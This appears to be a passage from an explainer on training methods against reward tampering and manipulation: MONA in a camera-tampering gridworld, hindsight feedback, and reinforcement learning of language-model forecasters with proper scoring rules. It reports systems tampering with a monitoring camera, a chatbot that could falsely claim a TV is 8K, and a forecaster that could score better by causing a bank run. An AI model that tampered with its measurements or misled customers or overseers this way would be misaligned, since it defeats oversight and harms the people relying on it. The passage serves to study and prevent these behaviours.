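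The third experiment used a puzzle on a small grid, watched by a camera that the system could tamper with. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed from the original data that the system tampered 91.5% of the time after ordinary training, but that after MONA training it never tampered and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time.

That overseer had perfect foresight. Heath also tried overseers that had to learn from examples which behaviour to approve. With the best of them, the system never tampered with the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. The poor performance may be due to too little training, since Heath trained the system for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Farquhar and colleagues found that an overseer with moderately inaccurate foresight could still be good enough if the system could plan a few steps ahead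 itself.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested approval that depends on outcomes. They gave a loan summary to a fixed copy of the model and based the approval on the resulting decision, instead of having the overseer predict whether the summary would be useful. The decisions became dependent on nationality again. They therefore consider approval safest when it rests on the overseer's own predictions, less safe when it depends on simulated results, and least safe when it depends on real ones. They mention the hindsight method of Liang and colleagues for dealing with flattery, but think foresight combined with better oversight will be safer for superhuman systems.

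MONA and hindsight feedback address different problems. MONA can't prevent a system from misleading the overseer in a single step. A shopping chatbot trained on customers' approval could still earn it by claiming that a 4K television was 8K. Feedback given in hindsight would expose that claim, but it might reward a longer plan that made the later result look good. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA because they thought people could still detect and correct most such plans.

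### Forecasts scored against real events

A system can't easily influence events that have already happened. Several groups have used such events to train language models to forecast, giving each model only the information available before the event. The model states a probability, and its reward depends on what happened.

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) points out that always saying 50% scores 0.25. If the true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is

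q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can change only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a score *strictly proper* if stating the true probability is the only way to get the best average.

If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecast of 70% has an average squared error of 0.21, and a forecast of 90% has one of 0.25. But when the event happens, the overconfident forecast has the smaller error (0.01 against 0.09), so the worse forecast scores better on a single result 70% of the time. The 70% forecast is better on average because its error is much smaller when the event doesn't happen (0.49 against 0.81). It would take about 84 independent events of this kind for the expected difference in average scores to reach twice its standard error. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that a forecast of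 70% can be well calibrated only as one of many, about 30% of which should turn out wrong.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used a different strictly proper score to train a model on 5,120 questions about events days or weeks ahead. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247, hardly better than always predicting 50%, to 0.179. The gap between its predicted probabilities and how often events happened fell by half. The trained model also beat a model seven times its size without this training, which scored 0.211.

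The choice of score still matters. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues compared five strictly proper scores on events 7 to 90 days ahead. All five improved the model's Brier score, from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173, but some of the resulting models were better calibrated than others.

An apparently harmless step in GRPO, dividing rewards by their standard deviation, can also undo the incentive for honesty. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, proved that this can change which probability the training favours. Suppose the true chance is 80% and the model's attempts are all close to that. A small change in the forecast affects the Brier score four times as much if the event fails to happen, so the rewards are four times as spread out. Dividing by the spread makes failures count only a quarter as much relative to successes.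 Training then pushes the forecasts as if the chance were

(0.8 × 4) / (0.8 × 4 + 0.2) ≈ 94%.

When Ye and colleagues left out the division, their model's probabilities improved, but it picked the most likely result about as accurately as before. The division may be one reason for the drift towards 0% and 100% that *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns about.

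### The cost of waiting

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, thought that waiting for events was too slow for training, so they generated about 52,000 questions from past news. They asked for names and places instead of yes or no, because bad reasoning gets a yes-or-no question right half the time. They found that rewarding only correct answers harmed calibration, while rewarding only the Brier score made the model explore less on hard questions, so they combined the two rewards.

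Ye and colleagues had the model forecast each event on several dates and scored every forecast against the same result, which gave them 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events. Training on all of these tasks lowered the average Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626, while training with only one date per event lowered it to 0.668. These questions had several possible answers, so the worst possible score was 2. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

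*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waited only a day for outcomes. It made forecasts at 8 p.m., looked up the results at 8:30 the next evening and updated the model. Three small models generally improved over eight days. But about 36% of the questions had no available answer in time, and the researchers discarded them. If postponed or disputed events differ from the rest, a model trained this way will learn less about them.

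Longer delays would be much harder to manage. In their comparison of scores, Turtel and colleagues trained each model for 200 steps. If each step had to wait 30 days for the outcomes of forecasts made by the latest version of the model, training would take more than 16 years. A developer could overlap the steps, but the model would then learn from forecasts made by much older versions of itself.

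Live forecasts can also influence events. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that strictly proper scores no longer guarantee honesty when this happens. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing if a widely trusted system forecasts 50%, but a 95% chance if the system forecasts 95%, because customers withdraw their money. The average Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25 for the first forecast and 0.0475 for the second, so the system gets a better score by causing a panic. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making forecasters compete to remove this incentive.

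| Method | What the evaluator sees | How the system could influence the measured result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hindsight | The advice, the customer's choice and a simulated result | By steering the customer's choice or misleading the simulator | None, if the simulator is available |
| MONA | Each step and any reasons given for it | By misleading the overseer | None |
| Forecasts of past events | The stated probability and the real result | It can't, because the event is over | None during training |
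| Live forecasts | The stated probability and the real result | By changing what people do | A day or more |

Developers can't use past events to train an adviser the way they can to train a forecaster. They can score any forecast of an election against the recorded result, but a record of what a customer bought doesn't show what would have happened if the customer had followed different advice. To find out, developers have to give that advice and wait, or simulate the result.

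A forecaster trained on real events might improve the simulations used in hindsight training, or the foresight of MONA's overseer. Farquhar and colleagues consider a similar setup in which the overseer relies on a prediction market. They warn that traders might correctly predict a high reward without noticing that the system would earn it in a way nobody wanted. The question put to the forecaster therefore matters as much as the forecaster's accuracy. A shop would learn more by asking the forecaster whether the customer will still be happy with the television in a year than by asking how many stars the customer will give the chatbot.
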